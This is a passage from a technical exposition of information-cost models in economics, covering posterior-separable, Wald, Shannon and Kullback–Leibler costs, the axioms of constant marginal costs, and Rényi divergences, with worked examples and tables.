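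A posterior-separable cost that uses a different $G$ at each prior lacks this property. Liang notes that the order in which the agent acquires two signals can then affect the total cost. For example, under the cost from the last section that divides squared changes in belief by the prior, with a multiplier of 1, learning the state for certain costs 1 at every prior. An agent who starts at even odds, runs the 80% test and then learns the state pays $0.36+1=1.36$. If she learns the state first, the 80% test adds nothing and she pays 1.

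This is not an indirect cost either. For very small steps, it equals twice the Shannon cost. An agent with a prior of 0.01 could therefore learn the state in small steps at a total cost of 0.112, and so would not learn it in one step at a cost of 1.

Bloedel and Zhong prove that an indirect cost is uniformly posterior-separable exactly when it satisfies a smoothness condition they call regularity. This condition requires the cost of experiments that rarely produce a result to be approximately posterior-separable, with a smooth enough function. Nearly all cost functions in applied work meet it. So if people learn in the least costly way and the resulting cost is smooth in this sense, that cost must be uniformly posterior-separable.

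Their condition on the direct cost is more demanding. The indirect cost is uniformly posterior-separable if and only if, for every experiment and prior, the agent can learn in tiny continuous steps, as in the Wald problem, at no greater cost than running the experiment at once, and all such continuous strategies cost the same. A laboratory that sells only complete tests does not meet this condition. When the condition holds, the direct cost of very small steps determines the whole indirect cost.

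For example, suppose there are two states and the direct cost of an experiment is the larger of its two KL divergences. A test that gives $x$ with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2 has divergences of 0.368 and 0.511, so it costs 0.511 in one step at every prior. The two divergences are almost equal for a tiny step, so learning in tiny steps reduces the expected cost to the average of 0.368 and 0.511 weighted by the agent's prior, which is 0.440 at even odds. The indirect cost is therefore the Wald cost.

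### Total Information and mutual information

Bloedel and Zhong recommend one uniformly posterior-separable cost for producing information and another for processing it. The first, which they call Total Information, is

$$C(\mu)=\sum_{i\ne j} q_i\,\gamma_{ij}\,D(\mu_i\|\mu_j),$$

where $\gamma_{ij}\ge 0$ says how hard it is to recognise that the state is $i$ rather than $j$. With two states and equal coefficients, it is the Wald cost. They prove that it is the only indirect cost under which two experiments that are independent given the state cost the sum of their separate costs, when both start from the same prior. The agent then pays the same whether she runs her tests one after another or orders them all at once.

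The Shannon cost does not have this property, because a second run of the 80% test adds less to it than the first. One person who runs the test twice therefore has a lower cost than the total for two people who each run it once.

For processing information, Bloedel and Zhong recommend mutual information, because it lets the agent ignore distinctions that do not matter to her. Caplin and colleagues assumed that nothing changes when states with the same payoffs are merged or when probability shifts between them. Bloedel and Zhong show that either half of this assumption, stated as a property of the cost, is enough to single out mutual information among the bounded uniformly posterior-separable costs. The second half fails for $G=\sum_i p_i^2$, for example. A test that reveals only whether a patient has an infection then costs 0.375 if the infection's two strains have probability 0.25 each,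 but 0.42 if their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1.

No cost can have all of these properties. In a newer version of the paper, Bloedel and Zhong (2025) propose two new indirect costs as compromises among them.

### A test whose cost falls with the prior

The best-known objection to the Shannon cost is the one about the laboratory's price list: the same test becomes cheaper as the agent becomes surer of the state. The table shows the costs of the 80% test and of the lopsided test with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, at two priors on state 1:

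| | Shannon, prior 0.5 | Shannon, prior 0.95 | Wald, prior 0.5 | Wald, prior 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% test | 0.193 | 0.039 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Lopsided test | 0.102 | 0.023 | 0.440 | 0.375 |

The Shannon cost of the 80% test falls by four-fifths when the prior rises to 0.95, and is only 0.0008 at a prior of 0.999. The Wald cost of the 80% test is the same at both priors, and that of the lopsided test changes only because one state takes longer to recognise than the other.

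Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2021), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, ask which costs of distributions of posteriors can come from assigning each experiment a cost that does not depend on the prior. They call these costs experimental. If the agent runs only one experiment, two distributions of posteriors must cost the same whenever the same experiment produces them from different priors. Apart from the cost that is always zero, no experimental cost can go to zero as the prior approaches certainty. This rules out the Shannon cost and every other bounded uniformly posterior-separable cost.

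Allowing the agent to learn in steps does not save these costs, as long as the price of each step does not depend on her beliefs. The proof constructs a strategy that would give her nearly all information for nearly nothing. With two states, it works like this:

1. Suppose a price list produces a cost that vanishes near certainty. An agent who is almost sure of state 1 can then learn the state for almost nothing. Some procedure therefore reveals the state and has a tiny expected bill, $b$, when state 1 is true. Its bill in state 2 may be very large.
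2. Now an agent at even odds runs the same procedure, but gives up as soon as her belief in state 1 falls below a small number $\alpha$.
3. As long as her belief in state 1 is at least $\alpha$, Bayes' rule implies that the results so far are at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely overall as they are in state 1. Her expected bill is therefore at most about $b/\alpha$. If the procedure has $b=\alpha^2$, the bill is at most about $\alpha$.
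4. She ends up either knowing the state or almost sure that it is state 2. As $\alpha$ shrinks, she learns practically everything and pays practically nothing.

Since the cost is continuous, learning the state for certain must be free, and so must every less informative experiment. In the published version, Denti and colleagues extend the argument to any finite number of states. The argument does not apply to the Wald cost, because under that cost learning the state for certain is infinitely costly at every prior.

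A second restriction is that the cost of any given experiment must be concave in the prior. The expected cost of a fixed plan is the average of its costs in each state, weighted by the prior, so it is linear in the prior. The agent picks the plan with the lowest expected cost, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. The Shannon cost satisfies this restriction, even though it is zero when the agent is already certain of the state, but Sims's fixed capacity does not.

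### Games

This dispute usually matters little in a decision problem with a known prior, because the agent has only one prior. It matters more in games, where a player's prior depends on what she expects the other players to do.

Denti and colleagues illustrate this with a bargaining game from Doron Ravid. A seller offers a good worth $v$ to a buyer at some price, and the buyer can accept or refuse. The offer is a complicated contract, so the buyer incurs an information cost to learn the price. Under the Shannon cost, any price up to $v$ can occur in an equilibrium where trade is certain. Suppose the buyer is sure that the price will be $t$. Learning about something she is already sure of has no cost, so she can check the price, accept if it is $t$ and refuse otherwise. The seller then has no reason to ask for another price, and the buyer's expectation is correct.

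This prediction depends entirely on the zero cost at certainty. Ravid eliminates most of these equilibria by requiring the buyer's strategy to remain optimal when the seller occasionally asks for other prices. In any remaining equilibrium with trade, the seller asks for $v$ and the buyer accepts with probability $1-\kappa/v$, where $\kappa$ is the multiplier on the Shannon cost. If the good is worth 10 and the multiplier is 2, the buyer rejects one offer in five.

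Denti and colleagues get a clear prediction without this extra requirement or a specific formula for the cost. They assume that every informative experiment has a positive cost that does not depend on the buyer's beliefs. Trade then cannot be certain in any equilibrium. If it were, the buyer would accept without reading the contract, to avoid the cost, so the seller would ask for the highest possible price. That price is above $v$, so the buyer would refuse. In any equilibrium where trade sometimes happens, the seller must sometimes ask for less than $v$ and sometimes for more, which gives the buyer a reason to read the contract. On average, the buyer gains from the deal.

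*Flexible Learning via Noise Reduction (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion in a different model of trade, in which the buyer learns about a product's quality. The cost of learning comes from the statistical process that generates the noise, and the model has a unique equilibrium outcome.

An economist can also keep the formulas of rational inattention. Denti and colleagues fix a reference prior, such as even odds, and charge for each experiment what it would cost at that prior. The 80% test then costs 0.193 whatever the agent believes. Matějka and McKay's choice formula still holds if one replaces the prior $q$ with the reference prior $r$ and multiplies the payoffs in each state by $q_i/r_i$. For the agent who guesses between two states for a prize of 1, with multiplier $1/\ln4$ and a prior of 0.6, the posteriors are 0.79 and 0.19 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The difference is small near the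 reference prior and grows as the agent becomes surer of the state.

### Does learning in steps justify the dependence?

Bloedel and Zhong reply that the objection assumes learning happens in one step. An agent who can learn in several steps chooses each one based on earlier results, so the number of steps she expects to take depends on her prior. Suppose state 1 means that a patient is healthy and state 2 that the patient is ill. A doctor runs the 80% test and repeats it only if the first result suggests illness. Each run has a fee of 1, whatever the prior. The expected number of runs, and therefore the expected total fee, is 1.26 if the patient is 90% likely to be healthy, 1.5 at even odds, and 1.74 if the patient is 90% likely to be ill.

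The same reasoning counts against the KL cost of Pomatto and colleagues as a description of learning in steps, because an experiment's KL cost is the same at every prior. With both weights equal to 1, the doctor's two-step procedure costs 2.50 as a single experiment, but at a prior of 0.9 she can carry it out in steps for 2.10. Bloedel and Zhong prove that, under a mild smoothness condition, no indirect cost is independent of the prior unless it is always zero.

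This reply shows that the cost of producing information can depend on the prior, which Denti and colleagues accept for learning in steps. They object to how freely the cost can vary with the prior. Bloedel and Zhong's own results support this objection. If the direct cost does not depend on the agent's beliefs, the indirect cost can be uniformly posterior-separable only when there are exactly two states, and then it has to be the Wald cost.

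To obtain the Shannon cost, an economist has to assume that each step becomes cheaper as the agent becomes surer, as in Morris and Strack's price of $p(1-p)$ per minute. Denti and colleagues call this circular, since it explains why the total cost depends on the prior by assuming that the cost of each step depends on the current belief. For the 80% test, learning in steps at prices that do not depend on beliefs gives the Wald cost of 0.832 at both priors in the table, so the whole fall in the Shannon cost from 0.193 to 0.039 comes from the assumed discount.

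One way to get a Shannon cost from fixed prices is to have the agent learn about many problems together. Suppose she faces many unrelated problems, is 95% sure of state 1 in each, and can ask yes-or-no questions at a fixed price. Asking about the problems one by one takes one question per problem. If she instead asks whether all five problems in a group are in state 1, and asks about each separately only when the answer is no, she needs 0.43 questions per problem on average. With larger groups and better questions she can get close to 0.29, the entropy of each problem in bits. The surer she is at the start, the closer the cost per problem gets to zero, even though the price of a question stays fixed. Denti and colleagues' theorem does not exclude this, because it concerns an agent who learns about one problem at a time. Hébert and Woodford point out that this justification fits communications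 engineering better than human choice, because a person usually has to act on one problem without waiting for many others.

The objection therefore holds for a single clinical trial or test well, and the Shannon cost is a poor model of what those cost. The objection is less clearly right about attention. Someone who skims a hundred routine reports for the few that contain a surprise is doing something close to asking about them in groups. But Ravid's buyer reads one contract from one seller, and nothing in the game explains why reading it should be free when she expects a particular price. Denti and colleagues think that costs defined on experiments can also describe attention, with mental effort in place of the laboratory's fee, and they regard the choice of cost as an empirical question.

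## Constant marginal costs and the Kullback–Leibler formula

Pomatto and colleagues (2023) ask what form the cost of an experiment must take if information has constant marginal costs, meaning that each independent repetition of an experiment costs the same. They prove that the only cost functions satisfying their four axioms are weighted sums of the KL divergences between the signal distributions in different states. They don't expect every real cost to satisfy the axioms, but propose starting the study of information with constant marginal costs, as economists usually do for ordinary goods.

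### The four axioms

The first axiom is that an experiment's cost depends only on its informational content, so two experiments that rank equally in the Blackwell order have the same cost. For example, if a laboratory prints each result on white or blue paper at random, the colour carries no information and must not change the cost. A buyer who shops around satisfies this axiom because she pays the lowest available price for a given content. The four axioms together imply that more informative experiments cost more, but this axiom alone does not.

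The second axiom is additivity. Let $\mu\otimes\nu$ be the experiment of running both $\mu$ and $\nu$, with results that are independent given the state. Then

$$C(\mu\otimes\nu)=C(\mu)+C(\nu).$$

Under constant marginal costs, calling 20 customers for a telephone survey costs twice as much as calling 10. The axiom also applies to different experiments, so a survey and a chemical analysis together cost the sum of their separate costs. An uninformative experiment must be free, because running it twice reveals no more than running it once, and its cost must therefore equal twice itself.

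Special cases of additivity were common in earlier models. In Wald's model, the cost of a sample is proportional to its size. Many models with normally distributed signals make the cost proportional to precision (one divided by the variance). Two independent normal measurements are as informative as one measurement whose precision is the sum of theirs, so this cost is also additive.

The third axiom concerns dilution. The diluted experiment $\alpha\cdot\mu$ runs $\mu$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise gives an empty signal, and it must cost

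$$C(\alpha\cdot\mu)=\alpha\,C(\mu).$$

Under this axiom, an experiment that fails half of the time costs half as much as the same experiment would if it always worked. Every posterior-separable cost satisfies the axiom because it is mixture linear. The axiom is weaker than mixture linearity, since it only covers mixtures with an empty experiment.

The last axiom, continuity, requires experiments that are close to each other to have similar costs, but "close" is difficult to define. Suppose a coin's bias depends on the state, and the agent tosses it $n$ times with probability $1/n$ and otherwise doesn't toss it. By additivity and dilution, this costs as much as one toss, whatever $n$ is. But when $n$ is 1,000, the agent learns nothing 99.9% of the time, so by most measures the experiment is close to an empty one, which costs nothing. The only cost that satisfies the other axioms and is continuous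 by those measures is the one that is always zero.

In their appendix, Pomatto and colleagues therefore argue for a stricter notion of closeness. Two experiments are close if, in each state, their log-likelihood ratios $\ln\frac{\mu_i(s)}{\mu_j(s)}$ have nearly the same distribution and moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) up to some fixed order. The rare batch of 1,000 tosses has the same mean log-likelihood ratio as a single toss, so it is no longer close to an empty experiment. The stricter notion weakens the axiom, because fewer pairs of experiments must have similar costs.

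### The formula and its coefficients

A cost function satisfies the four axioms exactly when there are non-negative numbers $\beta_{ij}$, one for each ordered pair of states, such that for every experiment

$$C(\mu)=\sum_{i\neq j}\beta_{ij}\,D(\mu_i\,\|\,\mu_j).$$

The cost function determines the coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ uniquely. Each $\beta_{ij}$ is the marginal cost of average evidence for $i$ over $j$ when $i$ is true, holding all other divergences fixed. This interpretation makes sense because the divergences can vary separately. Pomatto and colleagues prove that for any experiment that provides some evidence for $i$ over $j$, another provides slightly more and has the same other divergences.

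With two states, two prices determine the whole list. Suppose a laboratory charges 8.32 for the 80% test and 4.25 for the lopsided test with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Then

$$0.832\,(\beta_{12}+\beta_{21})=8.32,\qquad 0.368\,\beta_{12}+0.511\,\beta_{21}=4.25,$$

so $\beta_{12}=6$ and $\beta_{21}=4$. If the laboratory's prices satisfy the axioms, a test that is right 90% of the time must cost 17.58 and one that is right 70% of the time must cost 3.39.

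The coefficients depend on which states the agent is trying to tell apart and how she can do so. Suppose she can draw balls from an urn, with replacement, for 1 each. If the urn holds either 80 red and 20 blue balls or the reverse, a draw is an 80% test with a divergence of 0.832, so $\beta_{12}+\beta_{21}=1/0.832=1.20$. If it holds either 99 red balls and 1 blue or the reverse, a draw has a divergence of 4.50 and the sum is only 0.22. The second pair of urns is easier to tell apart, so the same amount of evidence costs less.

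With $n$ states there are $n(n-1)$ coefficients, so a doctor considering ten diseases has 90. Pomatto and colleagues count this as a drawback, because so many coefficients are hard to measure. But separate coefficients also let the cost reflect which diseases resemble each other. Two viral infections may be harder to tell from each other than from a bacterial one, and the doctor's coefficients can differ accordingly. If all pairs of states are equally hard to tell apart, an economist can set all the coefficients equal.

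The two coefficients for a single pair of states can also differ. Pomatto and colleagues use Karl Popper's example of the hypothesis that all swans are white. Someone who looks up at the sky has a small chance, say 1%, of seeing a black swan if any exist, and a 0.01% chance of thinking she sees one if none do. It is not clear how anyone would carry out the reverse experiment, which has a 1% chance of indicating that all swans are white if they are, and a 0.01% chance if they are not. If the coefficient for evidence that favours "all white" when it is true is 1 and the other coefficient is 0, looking at the sky costs 0.0095 and the reverse experiment costs 0.0362. As the probabilities in the example shrink, the ratio of these costs grows without limit.

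### One run, two runs, ten runs

The Kullback–Leibler cost differs most clearly from the Shannon cost when the agent repeats a test. The table gives the total cost of several independent runs of the 80% test, with an even prior, a Shannon multiplier of 1 and both KL coefficients equal to ½.

| Runs | Shannon cost | KL cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 1.664 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 4.159 |
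| 10 | 0.648 | 8.318 |

The KL cost doubles when the number of runs doubles. Under the Shannon cost, ten runs cost only 3.4 times as much as one, and the total can never exceed 0.693, the entropy of the prior, however many times the agent runs the test. This is a sensible limit on how much she can learn about a question with two answers, but not on what a laboratory would charge to run the tests.

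### Why only the KL divergence remains

The proof works with the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio in each state. For two states, call this ratio $\ell$. When state 1 is true, one run of the 80% test gives $\ell=\ln 4$ with probability 0.8 and $\ell=-\ln 4$ with probability 0.2. The proof has five steps.

1. If two experiments have the same distribution of $\ell$ in each state, they have the same informational content. By the first axiom, the cost is therefore a function of these distributions alone.
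2. When the agent runs two independent experiments, their log-likelihood ratios add up.
3. Only the first few moments of $\ell$ matter. Suppose $\mu$ and $\nu$ agree in all the moments that the continuity axiom mentions. Run $\mu$ $n$ times with probability $1/n$, otherwise do nothing, and do the same with $\nu$. The two new experiments still agree in those moments, and their distributions differ by at most $1/n$. As $n$ grows they become arbitrarily close, so the difference between their costs goes to zero. But by additivity and dilution they cost the same as $\mu$ and $\nu$ for every $n$, so $\mu$ and $\nu$ must have the same cost.
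4. One can convert the moments into cumulants, which are combinations of moments that add up when independent quantities add up. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The cost is then an additive function of finitely many cumulants. Since it is never negative, it has to be a weighted sum of them.
5. Dilution eliminates every cumulant but the first.

The 80% test illustrates the last step. When state 1 is true, $\ell$ has a mean of 0.832 and a variance of 1.230. Two runs double both numbers, so additivity alone would allow a cost that includes the variance. If the agent instead runs the test with probability one-half, the mean halves to 0.416, but the variance falls only to 0.788, more than half its original value, because the squared mean subtracted in the variance falls to a quarter. Every later cumulant also contains products of moments, and Pomatto and colleagues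 show that no combination of these cumulants scales in proportion to the probability of running the test.

The cost is then a weighted sum of the means of $\ell$ in the two states, which are $D(\mu_1\|\mu_2)$ in state 1 and $-D(\mu_2\|\mu_1)$ in state 2. The weights must have signs that make the cost non-negative for every experiment, which gives the formula. With more states, the same steps apply to the log-likelihood ratios of all pairs at once.

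The formula implies that an experiment that ranks higher in the Blackwell order never costs less, which the first axiom did not assume. This is because adding noise to an experiment never raises a KL divergence. If all the coefficients are positive, the higher-ranked experiment costs strictly more.

### States that are numbers

Suppose the agent measures something with normally distributed error. In state $i$ her reading is $m_i$ plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so the measurement costs

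$$\sum_{i\neq j}\beta_{ij}\,\frac{(m_i-m_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Halving the variance doubles the cost.

When the states are numbers, such as a person's height, two further assumptions determine the coefficients. First, for a given number of states, $\beta_{ij}$ depends only on the distance $d=|i-j|$, so we can write it as $f(d)$. Second, measuring the state with a standard normal error costs the same whatever values the state can take. For example, measuring a person's height with a given instrument costs the same whether the agent already knows that it is between 160 and 180 centimetres or between 190 and 210.

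With two states at distance $d$, this measurement costs $2f(d)\,d^2/2=f(d)\,d^2$. It must not depend on $d$, so $f(d)$ is a constant divided by $d^2$. With more states, the sum of $f(d)\,d^2$ over all pairs must stay the same when one state moves and the others don't. Pomatto and colleagues show from this that $f(d)\,d^2$ is a straight line in $d$. If the line sloped, spreading the states out would change the sum, so it must be flat. With $n$ states, the result is

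$$\beta_{ij}=\frac{\kappa}{n(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{(i-j)^2}.$$

A normal measurement with variance $\sigma^2$ then costs $\kappa/(2\sigma^2)$, which matches the familiar assumption that cost is proportional to precision. The formula extends this assumption to experiments that are not normal.

The distance between states can greatly affect the cost. Pomatto and colleagues let the state be GDP per person, a whole number from 20,000 to 80,000, and compare the cost of learning whether it is above 50,000 with the cost of learning whether it is even. If both questions are answered with the same accuracy, the cost of each is proportional to the sum of the coefficients over all pairs of states with different answers. With coefficients $\kappa/(i-j)^2$, this sum is about $22\kappa$ for the first question and about $148{,}000\,\kappa$ for the second. Under the Shannon cost with a uniform prior, the two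 questions cost almost the same.

Neither assumption always holds. A measuring tape is less precise for a field than for a person, and Pomatto and colleagues partly allow for this by restricting the states to an interval. People also find it harder to tell 101 pennies in a jar from 102 than to tell 1 from 2, a pattern psychologists call Weber's law. Replacing $i-j$ by $\ln(i/j)$ in the formula accounts for this, and makes evidence that separates 101 from 102 about 5,000 times as costly as evidence that separates 1 from 2.

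### The cost in terms of beliefs

The KL cost is posterior-separable at every prior $q$, and Bayes' rule gives the function of beliefs behind it. If a signal $s$ leads to posterior $p$, then

$$\ln\frac{\mu_i(s)}{\mu_j(s)}=\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}-\ln\frac{q_i}{q_j},$$

and $\mu_i(s)$ is $p_i/q_i$ times the overall probability of $s$. Substituting both into the formula gives $C(\mu)=\mathbb{E}[G_q(p)]-G_q(q)$ with

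$$G_q(p)=\sum_{i\neq j}\beta_{ij}\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

The prior $q$ appears in this formula, which is why the cost is not uniformly posterior-separable.

An economist can make it so by letting the coefficients vary with the prior, and there is only one way to do it. Suppose the agent runs an experiment, reaches posterior $p$ after signal $s$, and only then runs a second one. Under a uniformly posterior-separable cost, splitting the plan into steps never changes the total. Within the whole plan, a divergence $D$ between $i$ and $j$ in the second step costs $\beta_{ij}(q)\,\mu_i(s)\,D$. Bought separately at the belief $p$, it has an expected cost of $\Pr(s)\,\beta_{ij}(p)\,D$. The two amounts must be equal, and since $\mu_i(s)/\Pr(s)=p_i/q_i$,

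$$\frac{\beta_{ij}(q)}{q_i}=\frac{\beta_{ij}(p)}{p_i}.$$

The coefficient must therefore be a constant times the prior probability of state $i$, which gives the cost that Bloedel and Zhong call Total Information. With coefficients that don't depend on the prior, the equation fails for every informative first step. An economist who wants constant marginal costs has to choose between coefficients that don't depend on the buyer's prior and a total cost that is the same however the buyer divides her learning into steps.

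### A curvature test for two states

For a uniformly posterior-separable cost with two states, the curvature of $G$ shows whether marginal costs are constant. Let $p$ be the probability of state 1 and define

$$\varphi(p)=p^2(1-p)^2\,G''(p).$$

The cost is additive exactly when $\varphi$ is affine (its graph is a straight line), and sub-additive exactly when $\varphi$ is concave. Sub-additivity means that two independent experiments never cost more together than separately.

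This follows from the cost of very weak experiments. In the two-state case of a formula from Hébert and Woodford, a very weak experiment costs approximately $\frac12\varphi(p)J$ at prior $p$, where $J$ measures the strength of its evidence and does not depend on the prior. Suppose the agent starts at prior $q$ and first runs some experiment $\mu$, which moves her belief to $p$. Under a uniformly posterior-separable cost, the weak experiment then adds $\frac12\mathbb{E}[\varphi(p)]J$ on average. Additivity requires this to equal $\frac12\varphi(q)J$, the cost of running the weak experiment alone. Since $\mu$ can produce any distribution of beliefs with mean $q$, $\varphi$ must be affine. If we require only that the weak experiment cost no more on average after $\mu$ than alone, $\varphi$ must be concave.

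These conditions are also sufficient. An agent can reproduce any experiment $\nu$ on two states by watching the noisy process of Morris and Strack and stopping according to the accumulated evidence. Up to a constant, $\varphi(p)$ is the cost per minute at belief $p$ for which watching costs the same as under $G$. If she has already seen the result of $\mu$, her belief at each moment is spread around the belief she would otherwise have had, and its average equals that belief. When $\varphi$ is affine, the spread leaves the expected cost per minute unchanged, so $\nu$ costs the same with or without $\mu$. When $\varphi$ is concave, the spread cannot raise the expected cost per minute, so $\nu$ costs no more after $\mu$ than without it.

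| Cost | $G(p)$ | $\varphi(p)$ | Two independent experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | $p(1-p)$ | cost less together |
| Wald | $(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $1$ | cost the same together |
| Logarithmic | $-\frac12\ln p-\frac12\ln(1-p)$ | $\frac12[p^2+(1-p)^2]$ | cost more together |
| Variance | $-p(1-p)$ | $2p^2(1-p)^2$ | depends on the prior |

Under the variance cost, a second run of a test can add less or more than the first, because its $\varphi$ is concave in the middle and convex near certainty. At even odds, the first run of the 80% test costs 0.090 and the second adds 0.042. At a prior of 0.05, the first run costs 0.0046 and the second adds 0.0083, because the first run often leaves the agent less certain than before.

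The logarithmic cost comes from Hébert and Woodford, who asked which neighbourhood-based costs have constant marginal costs. The answer is the sum of the Shannon and logarithmic costs, though they first guessed that it would be a member of their family between the two. This is easy to check with two states, because the two functions $\varphi$ add up to ½ at every belief. From even odds, one run of the 80% test costs $0.193+0.223=0.416$ under the sum, and two runs cost $0.319+0.513=0.832$, twice as much.

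Every affine $\varphi$ has the form $b_{12}\,p+b_{21}(1-p)$, and the matching cost is Total Information with coefficients $b_{12}$ and $b_{21}$. Hébert and Woodford doubt that costs should always be additive. When someone is trying to tell two similar states apart, each further gain in sharpness may be harder than the last, so her marginal costs may increase.

### Testing additivity

Additivity often fails for ordinary commercial reasons. Suppose a survey costs 50 to design and 5 per call. Ten calls then cost 100 and twenty cost 150, not the 200 that the axiom requires. After the firm pays for the design, the remaining costs are additive, so the KL cost can describe the decision to make more calls, but not the decision to start the survey. If customers with a rare complaint are hard to find, twenty interviews cost more than twice as much as ten. Two tests that use the same blood sample also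 break the axiom, because the nurse draws blood only once. Anyone can detect these failures from invoices, without observing choices.

Additivity also makes the cost of certainty infinite. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls that are either all red or all blue. One draw reveals the color and a second adds no information, so the first two axioms imply that two draws cost both the same as one and twice as much. The cost of a draw must therefore be zero or infinite. In general, a test that reveals the state is more informative than any number of runs of the 80% test, so its cost is infinite if the 80% test has a positive cost.

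Pomatto and colleagues call this an important limitation, because many economic models let people learn for certain which of several groups the state belongs to. The limitation matters little when the evidence comes from samples, which never quite rule anything out, but it matters a great deal when a clerk can look up the answer in a file for a small fee.

### Does dilution follow from repetition?

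In the 2019 version of their paper, Pomatto and colleagues justify linear dilution with two strategies: choosing at random whether to run the full test, and repeating a diluted test until it works. The same strategies also force linear dilution when people learn in steps. If the 80% test costs 0.832, a diluted version that works one time in ten must cost 0.083. If it cost more, running the full test with probability one in ten would cost less on average, and if it cost less, repeating it until it worked would cost less on average than running the full test.

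Repetition requires that the agent can see whether an attempt worked, has time to try again and faces the same cost each time. A doctor who needs a result this afternoon cannot wait for ten attempts, so an unreliable test may well cost her less than its proportional share. *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence* (Bordoli and Iijima, 2025) relaxes linear dilution to mixture convexity and additivity to sub-additivity. If one keeps additivity and drops only dilution, the Rényi divergences become possible costs.

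This argument is also in tension with the formula it supports. An agent who may repeat a failed test may also stop early when the first result is clear enough. At some priors she can then undercut the KL cost, as the doctor did by repeating the 80% test only after a sign of illness. An economist can avoid the problem by treating linear dilution as a description of a price list instead of deriving it from repetition.

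### Is continuity necessary?

Continuity is the hardest axiom to judge from experience, and Pomatto and colleagues prove that they can do without it when there are two states. They consider only bounded experiments, whose likelihood ratios stay below some limit, and strengthen the first axiom to require that an experiment higher in the Blackwell order never costs less. By an earlier theorem, every additive cost of this kind is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence. They then run an experiment $n$ times with probability $1/n$, which by additivity and dilution must cost the same as running it once. As $n$ grows, the KL divergence stays the same and every other Rényi divergence goes either to zero or to infinity, so only the KL divergence can have any weight.

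They conjectured that continuity is unnecessary for any number of states, but described the theorem they would need as "currently out of reach". That theorem now exists. In *All you need is log*, Balsubramani (2026) gives a complete list of the additive measures of difference among any finite number of distributions that never rise when someone adds noise. The basic measures are KL divergences between pairs of states, logarithms of weighted products of the distributions, and limits of these logarithms. Balsubramani credits other researchers with first proving the result for finitely many signals.

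The argument for two states carries over to this list. Take an experiment that has a different signal distribution in each state, and run it $n$ times with probability $1/n$. As $n$ grows, each pairwise KL divergence stays the same, while each of the other measures goes to zero or to infinity. Those that go to zero never exceed the largest pairwise KL divergence, so their combined contribution also goes to zero. Since the cost must stay the same, the other measures all have zero weight. So for bounded experiments with any number of states, the KL formula follows from additivity, linear dilution and the Blackwell order alone. Normal signals are unbounded, because an extreme reading can favour one state over another by any factor, so the proof by Pomatto and colleagues still relies on continuity for them.

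## Additive costs and Rényi divergences

Keeping additivity but dropping linear dilution allows many more cost functions than the KL formula. With two states, they all come from a family of divergences that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. Rényi divergences are easy to confuse with the entropies he also introduced, because both families have a parameter called the order and reduce to a familiar quantity at order 1.

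### Entropy, divergence and α-mutual information

The Rényi entropy of a belief $p$, at order $t$, is

$$H_t(p)=\frac{1}{1-t}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\,t},\qquad t>0,\ t\neq1,$$

and it approaches Shannon entropy as $t$ approaches 1. At even odds between two states it equals $\ln 2=0.693$ for every order. At a belief of 0.8, order 2 gives $-\ln(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.386$, compared with Shannon's 0.500. As the order goes to infinity the value falls to $-\ln 0.8=0.223$, which information theorists call the min-entropy.

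The Rényi divergence compares the signal distributions in two states:

$$R_t(\mu_1\|\mu_2)=\frac{1}{t-1}\ln\sum_s\mu_1(s)^t\,\mu_2(s)^{1-t}.$$

It approaches the KL divergence as $t$ approaches 1. For the 80% test, order 2 gives $\ln(0.64/0.2+0.04/0.8)=\ln3.25=1.179$.

Rényi entropy is a function of a single belief about the state, so a prior is needed to turn it into a cost. The expected reduction in Rényi entropy is a uniformly posterior-separable cost with $G=-H_t$. Rényi divergence is a function of the experiment itself, so it requires no prior.

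The expected fall in Rényi entropy does not have constant marginal costs. At order 2 and even odds, one run of the 80% test costs 0.307 and two runs cost 0.392, which is 1.27 times as much instead of twice. If the agent gives state 1 a probability of only 5%, the first run costs 0.0019 and the second adds 0.0140, over seven times as much. Every other order fails too, because the total cost of repeated runs can never exceed $\ln2$, just as under the Shannon cost.

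Rényi entropy does add up when the agent learns about unrelated questions. If two patients' conditions are independent and each test concerns only one patient, the expected fall in entropy from both tests is the sum of the two expected falls. This result does not carry over to repeated tests on the same patient, which is the case the additivity axiom covers.

At high orders the cost can be negative. Suppose an agent who is 90% sure of state 1 runs an experiment that leaves her with a belief of either 0.8 or 1, with equal probability. The min-entropy is 0.105 beforehand and 0.112 on average afterwards, so the experiment costs −0.006. This happens because the min-entropy is not a concave function of beliefs. The order-2 entropy is concave with two states but not with three. Moving from beliefs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to either certainty of state 1 or beliefs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with equal probability,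 raises the average order-2 entropy from 0.205 to 0.208. For orders up to 1, the entropy is always concave, so the cost is never negative.

A third object with a similar name, α-mutual information, goes back to the statistician Robin Sibson in 1969. Ordinary mutual information equals the smallest expected KL divergence between the signal distributions $\mu_i$ and any single distribution $\nu$ that does not depend on the state. Sibson's version does the same with a Rényi divergence:

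$$I_t(\mu)=\min_\nu\ \frac{1}{t-1}\ln\sum_i q_i\sum_s\mu_i(s)^t\,\nu(s)^{1-t}.$$

It uses the prior $q$, like mutual information, and it compares each state with a common average instead of comparing states with each other. As a cost of attention it adds one parameter to the Shannon cost, and that parameter changes how strongly the agent's beliefs respond to incentives. With an even prior and order 2, the three quantities are:

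| Order 2 | 80% test once | 80% test twice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in Rényi entropy | 0.307 | 0.392 |
| α-mutual information | 0.307 | 0.409 |
| Rényi divergence | 1.179 | 2.357 |

The first two agree for one run because the 80% test is symmetric, but they differ after a second run because only the divergence doubles. α-mutual information is not posterior-separable either, except at order 1. Bloedel and colleagues extend mutual information more broadly with a class they call f-information, which starts from divergences among all the signal distributions at once and includes the posterior-separable costs.

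### What the order does

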